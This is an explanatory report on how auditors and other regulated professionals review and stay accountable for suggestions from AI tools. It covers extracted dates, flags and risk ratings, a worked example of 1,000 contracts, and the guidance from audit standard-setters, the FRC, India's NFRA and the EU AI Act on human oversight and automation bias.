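# Human accountability for AI-suggested judgements in auditing and other regulated professions

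## What the tool proposes and what the professional signs

Under human accountability for AI-suggested judgements, a software tool proposes an answer, and a qualified person accepts, changes or rejects it and is accountable for the result. Audit firms, hospitals and law firms all use tools in this way. A proposed risk rating has no effect until an auditor adopts it, and a mark on a scan doesn't affect a patient's treatment until a radiologist acts on it. The reviewer may override any suggestion and is responsible for whatever he or she lets through. This working rule, the adjust-or-override norm, relies heavily on the reviewer's check. How reliable that check is depends on what the tool has proposed, because some suggestions are far easier to verify than others.

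### What an audit is for and who does it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and the shareholders and lenders who rely on those statements cannot inspect the books themselves. An independent auditor examines the statements and gives a written opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a wrong or missing figure or disclosure, whether through error or fraud. It is material if it could reasonably influence decisions that readers base on the statements. Auditors offer "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty, partly because they test much of a company's activity by sample.

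The risk of material misstatement is the risk that the financial statements contain a material error before the auditor has tested anything. It depends on how prone an item is to error by its nature and how likely the company's own controls are to miss the error. Auditors assess this risk area by area and gather more or better evidence where they judge it higher.

Small details can change how much revenue a company reports. Suppose a customer pays £120,000 for twelve months of service starting on 1 December, and the company's financial year ends on 31 December. The company should book one month's revenue, £10,000, this year. If it records the start date as 1 October, it books £30,000 instead. A single £20,000 error hardly matters to a large company, but the same error across several hundred contracts might.

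Audit firms have traditionally used large teams of junior accountants for the labour-intensive work, supervised by a few senior staff (*AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*, The Irish Times, 2026). The juniors request documents, compare them with the ledger and record what they find. A manager plans and supervises the work. The engagement partner leads the audit, settles the hardest questions and is responsible for the report.

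The audit file, or working papers, links these layers by recording what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The manager reviews the junior's papers, and the partner reviews the most sensitive parts of the file. A second reviewer usually works from this record and does not repeat the test. The partner therefore signs a single opinion that rests on thousands of small decisions to accept a date, a match or an explanation, most of them made by more junior people.

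### What AI tools in audits do in late 2026

Two years ago AI tools had little part in those small decisions. In July 2024 staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, reported on conversations with several audit firms, mainly larger ones, in the *Staff Update on Outreach Activities*. The firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as writing first drafts of memos and searching internal guidance. Some did not allow it in audit procedures at all. Most saw potential for it in planning and performing audits, and possible future uses included risk assessment.

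The four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) have since built AI agents into the platforms on which their staff run audits. An agent here is software built around a language model that works through several steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one. EY (2026) announced in April that it was embedding agents in EY Canvas, the platform that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits, and that it expected the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. Deloitte (2026) followed in June with a network of agents in its platform, Omnia, for nearly 85,000 staff. According to CFOtech UK, the agents' tasks include identifying potential risk factors, extracting data, drafting documentation and producing preliminary conclusions for a professional to review.

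KPMG (2025) announced agents on its platform, Clara, for substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves for misstatements. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) described a planned pilot of "orchestration agents", which choose and launch other agents, in work that included testing revenue processes. In November 2026 the firm launched Clara intelligence in the United States, where, according to KPMG (2026), auditors "direct and review agent-orchestrated workflows".

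According to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC’s Next Generation Audit* (2025), PwC's Evidence Match tool covers payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash, and the firm hoped to have an end-to-end AI-integrated process in place for 2026 audits. PwC Australia describes agents that assess risk, design the audit plan and test balances, with auditors involved for context and decisions.

Nearly all of this comes from the firms, and the headcounts measure how many people use a platform, not how often an agent's output ends up in an audit file. The Irish Times reported a more concrete example in November 2026. In an experiment in Britain, KPMG ran more than 100 agents on the accounts of an unnamed FTSE 250 company, in parallel with a conventional audit. The agents gathered, analysed and documented data, and drafted conclusions. Staff set the objectives, checked the work periodically and challenged the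 conclusions. An audit partner "signed off" the result as an exercise, but KPMG did not rely on it for the real opinion.

KPMG's head of audit in Britain said the AI had in some situations asked better questions than the regular team. She also said a person had to step in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. She added that few companies have data clean enough for the agents, and that the technology is not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits. The firm plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits.

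This is in slight tension with EY's announcement that AI is already embedded in every phase of the audit, but the two accounts are probably compatible. A platform can offer a tool for each phase while no team yet lets agents carry a large audit through all of them. Most auditors in late 2026 are therefore likely to encounter AI mainly as suggestions within particular tasks, and those suggestions are likely to be dates, flags or ratings.

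### Checking a date, a flag and a rating

Clara produces something close to all three. According to Microsoft, which supplies the underlying technology, it analyses documents and extracts attributes from them. KPMG claims that Clara's analysis of every transaction can reveal anomalies that sampling might miss. Clara's tools also score each transaction to guide risk assessment and testing.

An extracted date is the easiest of these to check. The reviewer finds the clause in the contract and compares the dates, which takes a minute or two if the tool cites the page. The check is harder when the tool has inferred the date. If a lease begins when the landlord hands over the keys, for example, the contract contains only that rule, and the date is in a handover note or an email. A later amendment may also have changed the date, and a reviewer who reads only the original contract will confirm the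 wrong one. Even so, there is a correct date, and a document usually records it. Volume also makes checking difficult. At two minutes each, 1,000 dates take about 33 hours.

A flag marks an item that, by the tool's criteria, needs attention. To check a flagged contract, the auditor reads it in full, traces the invoices and looks for proof of delivery. The flag means that the contract's revenue is more likely than usual to be wrong, so it may have been justified even if the revenue turns out to be correct. But many flags turn out to mark nothing of interest. The audit firm PKF, in an article on Mondaq that also serves as its marketing, describes a mid-sized company whose AI tools analysed every transaction. Not all the flagged items were real risks, and sometimes the "issue" was ordinary business complexity.

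Items the tool should have flagged but did not are much harder to find. Checking the flagged items will not reveal them directly, so the reviewer has to read unflagged items, even though the usual reason for having the tool is to avoid reading most of them.

A risk rating differs from both, because no document contains the answer. Whether the risk of misstatement in revenue is moderate or high depends on the business, the pressure on its managers, the quality of its controls and how much weight each of these deserves. The reviewer can check the facts behind the rating, but can check the rating itself only by assessing the risk independently and comparing the results.

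Later events give only limited evidence of whether a risk rating was right. If the team rates revenue as low risk and finds no misstatement, the rating may have been right, or the lighter testing that followed from it may have missed a misstatement. Finding a misstatement in an area rated low risk does not prove the rating wrong either, just as one rainy day does not disprove a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. KPMG says that Clara's agents document their reasoning at every step. The reviewer can read and challenge that reasoning, but it is the tool's own output and cannot serve as independent evidence for the rating.

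Auditors' own impressions are similar. Jette Fabian and Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel surveyed experienced auditors at a German Big Four firm about a tool for auditing management reports, the narrative reports that accompany German accounts. The tool finds passages, links them to the legal disclosure requirements and offers suggestions for the auditor to review. According to the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026), the auditors saw gains in speed and quality on standardised tasks, and limits where the work depended on managers' discretion or nuances of language. The survey recorded perceptions and did not measure how often the suggestions were right. Still, the tasks on which the auditors valued the tool most were broadly those where a suggestion is easiest to verify.

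### One thousand contracts

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer contracts, and its auditors use a tool that makes all three kinds of suggestion. The tool reads every contract, extracts each start date, flags 60 contracts as higher risk and proposes a risk rating for revenue as a whole. Fifty contracts are actually higher risk, and the tool has flagged 40 of them.

| | Truly higher risk | Not higher risk | Total |
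|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unmarked | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, lists contract review among the current and potential uses of AI in audits, and its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes a similar tool. A language model first extracts specified content from each contract. Some of this content needs no interpretation, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit, and some needs evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A separate component then turns the results into a risk score, and the contracts that score above a threshold become the sample the auditors test. The firm sets the threshold, so it partly controls how many contracts are flagged. With a lower threshold, the tool would probably catch some of the ten contracts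 it missed, but the auditors would have more to test.

The tool in the example classifies 970 of the 1,000 contracts correctly, or 97 per cent, but a tool that flagged nothing would score 95 per cent because higher-risk contracts are rare. Two other figures are more useful. The tool is right on 40 of its 60 flags, or two in three, and it finds 40 of the 50 higher-risk contracts, or 80 per cent. In a real audit nobody has the column headed "truly higher risk", so the reviewer sees only the totals on the right, 60 and 940, and has to work out the rest.

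Each suggestion can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes. Leaving a contract unmarked also counts as a suggestion, since in practice the reviewer takes it to mean that the contract needs no special attention.

The arrangement works as intended when the reviewer follows a correct suggestion. The 40 properly flagged contracts get closer testing, and the 930 ordinary ones do not.

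When a reviewer follows a wrong suggestion, the harm depends on whether the tool flagged an item needlessly or missed one. The 20 needless flags waste some hours, and testing will probably show that most of them are harmless. The ten missing flags are more serious because a reviewer who follows the tool does nothing, which leaves no trace in the file for a manager to question. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, or to miss what it left out, automation bias.

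A reviewer can also reject a correct suggestion. An auditor who has just cleared several harmless flags may dismiss the next one as more business complexity when it is one of the 40. Auditors dismiss flags routinely, so the record of this mistake looks much like a record of good judgement.

The last possibility is that the suggestion is wrong and the reviewer rejects it. This outcome is the reason to have a reviewer, but it helps only if the replacement is better. An auditor who notices a wrong start date might replace it with the signature date, which is also wrong if service began a month later.

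Suppose the reviewer tests all 60 flagged contracts, then reads another 60 drawn at random from the 940 unflagged ones. This doubles the reading and gives slightly less than an even chance of reading any of the ten contracts the tool missed. For a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one, the reviewer would have to draw about 240. To be sure of finding all ten, the reviewer would have to read every unflagged contract, and the tool would have saved no reading. A reviewer who knows the business can do better than random drawing, for instance by starting with the largest contracts or those signed in the last week of the year.

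If the tool derives its proposed rating for revenue partly from its own flags, the ten missed contracts lower that rating. A reviewer who compares the rating with the flags will find that they agree, but the agreement is no evidence that either is right, because both rest on the same omission. The lower rating also leads to less testing of revenue, which makes it less likely that anyone will find the ten contracts by chance. The file may therefore look in order to the engagement partner, with 1,000 dates, 60 tested contracts and a rating that fits them.

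### Radiology and legal work

Other professions have close equivalents. A tool that reads chest scans may measure a nodule (a value to check against the image), mark a suspicious region (a flag) and estimate the chance of cancer (a rating). The radiologist signs a report on the whole scan, including the regions the tool left unmarked. Medicine has an advantage over auditing because a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the tool or the radiologist was right. In legal work, a case citation in a drafted brief is like the extracted date, because a lawyer can look the case up and read it. Tools that sort documents for a lawsuit flag the relevant ones, and lawyers can sample the unflagged documents to estimate how much the tool missed. An estimate that a claim has a 70 per cent chance of success is a rating, and even the final judgment will not show whether 70 was right.

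## What auditing rules require of the person who reviews AI output

None of the main auditing standards lets an auditor blame a tool for a wrong opinion, but they are much less definite about how closely the auditor must check the tool's output. Since 2025, regulators in Britain and India and the body that sets the international standards have published relevant guidance, all of it optional.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which most countries adopt, sometimes with changes. The British versions are labelled ISA (UK). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets them for audits of most private companies.

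### The partner, the firm and the evidence

ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner responsible for the quality of an individual audit. The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to determine whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are sound. The partner also takes responsibility for directing and supervising the team and for the review of its work. The partner need not read every paper, but must review those on significant matters and be satisfied before signing that the team has enough evidence.

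This standard treats an AI tool as a technological resource, and the partner must make sure that the audit has suitable resources. Because the tool is not a member of the team, supervision and review apply to the person who used it. If a junior accepts a start date that the tool suggested, the manager reviews the junior's work, but nobody checks the suggestion itself again unless the manager questions the junior's acceptance of it. The standard's explanatory notes do list automation bias among the biases that can weaken professional scepticism, which is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically.

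ISQM 1 requires the firm as a whole to run a system of quality management that gives it reasonable assurance that its staff carry out audits in line with professional standards. As part of that system, the firm must obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and see that staff use it properly. According to the FRC, firms often meet this duty through certification, in which the firm itself tests a tool and approves it for a stated use.

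ISA 500 requires the auditor to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. When a tool extracts a date from a contract, the evidence is the contract itself. A flag or a risk rating mainly helps the auditor decide where to look for evidence and how much to gather. An auditor who cites a tool's low risk rating as a reason to believe the revenue figure is treating a guide for planning tests as a test result.

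Under ISA 230, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand from the working papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its significant judgements.

The IAASB has also addressed overreliance, the danger that auditors depend too heavily on technology. *Technology Frequently Asked Questions*, hosted by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), covers overreliance both on information from the company's own systems and on the output of the auditor's tools. An auditor can do both at once. For example, a tool that reads a company's contract database repeats any error in it, and the auditor may trust the tool and the database without checking either. The paper helps auditors apply the ISAs but does not replace them.

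### The American rules

The PCAOB's standard AS 1000 requires due professional care, which means reasonable care and diligence together with professional scepticism. Under AS 1201, the engagement partner is responsible for supervising the work, with help from other team members. How much supervision a task needs depends partly on the nature of the work, the risk of misstatement, and the knowledge, skill and ability of the person doing it. A tool's error rate doesn't clearly fit any of these factors, though a partner could reasonably treat it as part of the nature of the work.

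More specific rules apply to technology-assisted analysis, the PCAOB's term for the computer analysis of electronic data. The Board amended AS 1105, on evidence, and AS 2301, on responses to risk, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so audits of calendar year 2026 are among the first affected. An auditor who uses electronic information from the company must evaluate whether it is reliable. If the analysis picks out items for further investigation, the auditor must determine whether they point to misstatements or weak controls. In the example of 1,000 contracts, the auditor could not clear the 60 flagged contracts as ordinary business complexity without looking into them. The amendments contain no separate test for generative AI.

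The rules may change further. In April 2026 the PCAOB asked for comments on its priorities up to 2030, and board member George Botic invited views on updating audit standards as the use of AI grows, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The Board had already delayed the start of QC 1000, the American counterpart to ISQM 1, and the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, told staff to prepare a further request for comment on it. He wants QC 1000 to be closer to the international standard where appropriate, and the request was likely to include a question about which of its requirements are unnecessary.

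The AICPA issued a practice aid for auditors of private companies in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the engagement partner should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and ensure that staff use them correctly. These duties concern the tools and their users, while checking whether a particular output is right remains part of ordinary supervision and review. The AICPA's chief auditor, Jennifer Burns, stressed that the auditor is still responsible for the opinion.

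In December 2026 the main standards stood as follows.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 220 (Revised) | The partner's responsibility for quality | In force for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022 |
| ISQM 1 | The firm's quality management | In force since 15 December 2022 |
| ISA 500 | Evidence | In force; the IAASB proposed a revision in August 2026 |
| ISA 230 | Working papers | In force |
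| AS 1000 (US) | Due professional care | In force for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
| AS 1201 (US) | Supervision | In force |
| AS 1105 and AS 2301, as amended (US) | Evidence and technology-assisted analysis | In force for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| QC 1000 (US) | The firm's quality control | Start delayed; parts under reconsideration in April 2026 |

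The proposed revision of ISA 500 would change the definition of audit evidence and strengthen the requirements on its relevance and reliability. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) notes that the IAASB has kept to general principles rather than writing rules for particular technologies. Even if the IAASB adopts the proposals unchanged, they will probably not prescribe a procedure for reviewing AI suggestions.

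### Three risks in the British guidance

The FRC's guidance of March 2026 comes closest to describing such a procedure. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance is the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI, and it does not respond to failings the regulator had found in audits. It is written for the central teams that build a firm's tools and write the methodology for them. Those teams decide how much checking the firm requires, and the reviewer on an audit works within their decisions. The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

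Output can be deficient because a language model invents information, leaves something out, distorts a passage, reasons badly or contradicts itself. The people who use the tool can also cause the fault. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool relies on outdated facts. In another, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and combine the results. The tool never looks for a weakness that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. When an agent does the work, a small error in one step can grow as later steps build on it. The agent can also drift from its goal as it repeatedly compresses the original instruction to save space. A reviewer who sees only the polished final output would struggle to notice either problem.

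Misuse of output occurs when a tool's output is correct but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant passages. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. An auditor may also treat a suggested risk assessment as the conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgement. Comparing the output with its source will not reveal this kind of mistake, because the output is correct.

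Non-compliant methodology is harder still for an individual reviewer to detect. The tool works and the auditor uses it as the firm instructs, but the audit falls short of the standards because the firm's instructions permit too little work. The FRC gives the example of tools that analyse every transaction, where the result for each item may be less conclusive than a traditional test of that item. A firm that counts this analysis as a full test of every transaction overstates its evidence, and a conscientious reviewer who follows the methodology will repeat the error.

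### What a competent review consists of

The FRC describes four mitigations for deficient output: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Good design includes splitting a task into smaller steps, making the tool cite its sources and using a second model to critique the first one's output. Staff education covers when to use a tool and what it tends to get wrong. Governance can be as strict as a library of prompts that auditors may not change on their own.

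To certify a tool, the firm tests it on ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that target its known weaknesses. The firm approves the tool for a particular use, so a materially different task needs further certification. Firms usually cannot inspect the data behind a language model or its internal logic, so testing the output matters more. If an update changes the tool's performance, the firm has a reason to certify it again.

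The mitigations can partly replace one another. If a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, the firm may require less review. It may need more review if auditors write their own prompts, because central testing then predicts their output less well. A firm may accept a higher risk of wrong output from an AI procedure, provided it expects the procedure to reduce the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. These trade-offs apply only to deficient output. To prevent misuse, the FRC recommends training, explanations built into the output and review by other members of the team. It also wants the people who write the methodology to work with the people who build the tool, so that the methodology stays compliant.

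The reviewer needs the competence to spot a fault, which may mean specialist expertise or close knowledge of the company. He or she should evaluate whether the output is:

- appropriate for its intended use
- complete
- accurate
- internally consistent
- consistent with what the reviewer knows about the company.

Throughout, the reviewer should apply professional scepticism, bear in mind the tool's main weaknesses and be aware of automation bias.

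These tests call for different amounts of work. A reviewer can judge whether the output is internally consistent by reading it alone, and can use existing knowledge to judge whether it fits the company. The reviewer has to consult the source to check accuracy, and has to read the parts the tool left out to check completeness, because a summary doesn't show what it omits. The FRC therefore suggests that a review may involve forming an independent view. For example, the reviewer may read the original document to check a summary, or identify risks independently and compare them with the tool's suggested list.

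The nature and extent of the review are matters of professional judgement. They depend on how much risk remains after other mitigations, whether review can reduce that risk, and how much harm an undetected error would do. When a firm uses AI agents, it also chooses control points at which a person inspects intermediate results or authorises the next step. The FRC recognises that neither review nor oversight reliably catches every fault, and gives this as a reason for a firm to control more tightly how staff use a tool.

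### Board minutes and customer contracts

The FRC applies these ideas to two tools at a hypothetical firm. One summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, which auditors read to learn about the business and look for signs of risk. The tool splits the minutes into labelled sections, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them and combines the results. It must cite a section for everything it includes, and it is instructed to include a matter when in doubt.

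The firm tests this tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, trains its staff and fixes the prompts in advance. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor rereads the cited passages more closely where the summary affects the risk assessment or conflicts with what he or she already knows about the company. The firm considered whether a more complex system might make the reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. Because a person reads the source, the firm can certify the tool with more errors than it would otherwise tolerate. The tool saves little reading, and its main benefit is to direct the auditor's attention and perhaps pick up a theme that the auditor would have missed.

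The other is the contract tool described earlier, which uses risk scores to choose the contracts that auditors test. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, decides the doubtful points that the tool refers to a person, and tests the selected contracts, but does not have to check the tool's classification of every contract. While testing, the auditor must watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly, including signs of unexpected risk among those it did not select.

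The firm's confidence in the sorting comes mostly from earlier work. Technical specialists choose the signs of risk and decide how much weight to give each. The certification team tests every prompt on contracts from different sectors and with different wording, including deliberately ambiguous passages to check whether the tool refers them to a person. The team also checks whether combinations of risk signs produce sensible scores.

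The firm then works backwards to decide how well the tool must perform. It starts with the assurance it needs about revenue and considers how much other audit procedures will provide. The contract procedure must provide the rest. How much it provides depends on how well the tool finds higher-risk contracts and how thoroughly auditors test the ones it selects. The firm already knows what testing it will require, so it can judge how effective the selection must be and set the threshold to match. It has no exact formula for this and relies on professional judgement and comparisons with other ways of choosing a sample.

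The auditor is therefore relying on the tool to perform as well on a real audit as it did in certification. The FRC calls performance in testing "a good proxy" for performance in use, given that nobody reviews each classification. That is reasonable if the company's contracts resemble the test contracts. But suppose the tool found 90 per cent of higher-risk contracts in testing and finds only 80 per cent at a company with unusual terms. Out of 50 higher-risk contracts, it would miss ten instead of five, and the auditor, who sees only a list of selected contracts, would have no direct sign that it was missing more.

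The example includes safeguards against this. The firm sets criteria for the companies and contracts on which teams may use the tool, and the tool refers a passage to the auditor when its confidence is low. But these referrals help only with errors in passages the tool flags, and the FRC warns that a tool can sound confident when it is wrong.

The human auditor is accountable for the result in both examples, but checks each output only for the minutes. For the contracts, certification replaces most of that check. This is sensible because reading every contract would defeat the purpose of the tool, and the tool only chooses a sample, which auditors then test themselves. But the partner who signs the opinion is relying on tests of the tool that colleagues in a central team ran, perhaps months earlier and on other companies' contracts. Saying that a human was "in the loop" does not show whether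 the auditor read the source or relied on such tests.

### What the audit file contains

Much of the evidence for the partner's reliance on a tool is kept outside the audit file, in the firm's central records. According to the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), these records should cover how the tool works, how the firm developed and certified it, when its use is appropriate, and what training is available. For a tool that performs audit procedures, the audit file should normally contain a brief description of the tool, its version, any settings or prompts the team chose, and why the tool suited this audit. The file should also explain how the team ensured the input data were complete and accurate and how it used the output.

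The regulator is wary of excessive paperwork, so it gives audit teams considerable discretion over what to document. A team that ran the tool several times may record only the final run. Tools that draft papers or answer questions about methodology may not need to appear in the file. If staff traced every output back to its cited source, the file can contain less about the tool, because the reader no longer has to trust the tool.

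The FRC's list doesn't include how many suggestions the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected. A file can therefore follow the guidance and still give a second reviewer little way to tell a careful check from a hurried one.

The same document gives an example of a careful check. A tool searches for unusual journals, which are entries in a company's ledger that someone could falsify to alter the results. It flags several because their values are uncommon for journals with that description at that time of posting. The audit team investigates and finds that the values are correct. It could have cleared the flags at that point, but the firm's methodology also requires it to understand why it was reasonable for the tool to flag these journals. The team realises that the other journals with the same description, which the tool did not flag, may be the unusual ones. It examines them and finds that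 they record genuine transactions but carry the wrong description.

### Whether firms know that their tools improve audits

Certification can replace a reviewer's check only if firms do it well and keep track of the results. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), published alongside the documentation guidance, examined certification at Britain's six largest audit firms: the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars. None of them formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. One firm compared usage with a target, which shows whether auditors have adopted a tool but not whether it helps them find misstatements.

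The firms did better at testing tools before release. All six checked that tools worked as intended, and most had well-established processes, though some had no formal written policy. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form; others relied on training material to tell staff about them. Some older tools had never been formally certified. One firm required recertification at least every three years. Most recertified a tool only when it changed, and often relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice that recertification was due.

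The FRC gathered this evidence in 2024, when the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids, not to assess risk or obtain audit evidence. They were also planning to adapt certification to the particular risks of AI, so practice may well have improved since. But the finding is serious for arrangements like the contract example, where the tool's measured performance is the reason for reducing human review, because a firm that tests a tool before release and afterwards counts only its users cannot tell whether it still performs as well.

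### Firmer advice in India

In July 2026, staff of India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), were more specific about some of these checks. According to NFRA's *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026), auditors cannot delegate responsibility for the opinion or use a tool to explain away an inappropriate conclusion. Tool output must meet the same tests of relevance and reliability as any other evidence.

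The staff warn that fluent, well-presented output encourages automation bias, which they treat as a matter of ethics as well as audit quality. An auditor who relies on a machine indiscriminately may breach the duties of competence and due care, even if the output looks credible.

The NFRA staff's list of things to avoid is more practical than most of the British guidance. Firms should not rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool independently, or let the time a tool saves reduce the time for review and challenge. Auditors should not accept a tool's classification of items as "low risk" without periodically testing it. For the 1,000 contracts, this would mean examining some of the 940 that the tool left unmarked. In the FRC's contract example, the auditor only has to stay alert while testing the others. The NFRA staff also expect documentation to show the extent of human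 review, which would give a second reviewer some of the information that the British list omits.

All of this is still only advice, and the staff state that their paper is not an NFRA policy, standard or recommendation. In September the NFRA set up a nine-member committee to advise on technology and audit quality, including the practical problems of using AI in audits (Chitravanshi, 2026, *NFRA sets up advisory panel on audit quality, AI and technology risks*).

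### Are the existing standards enough?

Regulators and standard-setters mostly defend the existing standards. The FRC maintains that AI leaves accountability unchanged. The NFRA staff argue that auditing standards are neutral about technology because they concern whether evidence is sufficient and appropriate, not how the auditor produced it. The IAASB consulted more than 240 auditors, regulators and technology specialists in the second half of 2025, and the summary in its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) describes ISQM 1 and ISA 220 as resilient.

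A good argument for this view is that rules about particular tools would date quickly, whereas a duty to obtain reliable evidence applies equally to a spreadsheet and an AI agent. It is also unsettled what counts as technology. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) includes the question of whether a term for technology also covers the platform that holds the audit file, or Excel when an auditor uses it for routine calculations. A detailed rule on reviewing "AI output" would be similarly difficult to define.

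However, the IAASB lists directing, supervising and reviewing work done with these tools among the practical challenges, and notes that firms differ significantly in the new safeguards they have adopted. Accounting Today's *IAASB to pursue non-authoritative guidance for AI* reports that participants in the consultation wanted firms to apply the standards more consistently and regulators to interpret them more consistently. The standards require a review but do not define what review is appropriate for AI suggestions. The FRC's examples range from reading the whole source to doing no item-by-item check, and both are acceptable in principle.

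No rule has ever fixed how much of a junior's work a manager must check, but a manager usually learns what a particular junior gets wrong and can ask how he or she reached a conclusion. An AI tool may produce thousands of suggestions, and the manager has to rely on the firm's tests to estimate how often they are wrong. If the firm does not monitor the tool on real audits, neither the manager nor a later inspector can tell how many errors a given amount of review is likely to miss. The existing standards are probably enough to establish who is responsible, but they give much less guidance on when that person has checked enough.

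In its *Technology Position Statement* (2024), the IAASB undertook to introduce requirements on the use of technology in audits, but in 2026 it chose non-authoritative guidance for the time being. The first of four parts of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* appeared in November 2026 and covers basic concepts and responsibilities. The part on how audit teams should use and oversee AI tools is due in April or May 2027, and it will not add requirements either. Firms may follow such guidance anyway. *AI related risks in audit*, from the accountancy body ACCA, already treats the British guidance as setting "key regulatory expectations". For now, though, each firm largely decides how much of a tool's output its auditors have to check.

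## What other professions and general AI law require

Lawmakers and regulators outside auditing have gone further in describing what a reviewer needs, such as training, information and the power to reject a suggestion. The EU's AI Act and lawyers' professional rules take a human reviewer as given and try to make the review effective. Data protection law and the American rule on clinical software instead relax other controls when a person is involved, which gives organisations a reason to involve someone in name only. Courts and regulators then have to decide when the person's involvement is too slight to count.

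### What the EU AI Act asks of sellers and users

The main duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or an employer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

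- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep the logs it generates for at least six months.

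Together these duties concern whether a reviewer can intervene. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. An override button alone would hardly meet that standard, because a recruiter who can't tell why a tool ranked an applicant last has little basis for moving the applicant up.

But neither article specifies how many outputs a reviewer must examine, how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch. The deployer also doesn't have to record why a reviewer agreed or disagreed. The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

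### Automation bias as a legal term

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, and they doubt that this fits the problem. The bias depends partly on screen design and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training and fatigue, which the deployer controls. They argue that the deployer's duty to supply training and support should also cover the bias. That reading is plausible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

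The wording also requires only that reviewers can "remain aware" of the bias, so a provider might add a warning to the manual and consider the matter closed. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures should make automation bias less likely. They also warn that a provider anxious to comply could fill the screen with expressions of doubt, and reviewers would then reject correct suggestions.

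Even on the stricter reading, a breach would be hard to prove. If a recruiter accepts a tool's wrong rejection of a candidate, that single case is weak evidence, because the recruiter may have read the application carefully and agreed. A pattern of quick approvals would be stronger evidence. If the logs show that the recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, an expert witness could reasonably conclude that nobody read the applications. Laux and Ruschemeier expect expert evidence of this kind to be the most practical way to prove a breach.

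There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment tool whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold. An investigator therefore could not simply count the reviewer's acceptance as an error. Risk ratings in auditing raise the same problem.

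*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could test whether oversight is effective, from simple checklists to costly experiments. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is at the checklist end of this range. Its questions include whether the tool offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether reviewers' disagreements feed into updates of the system. A deployer could answer yes to all of these and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

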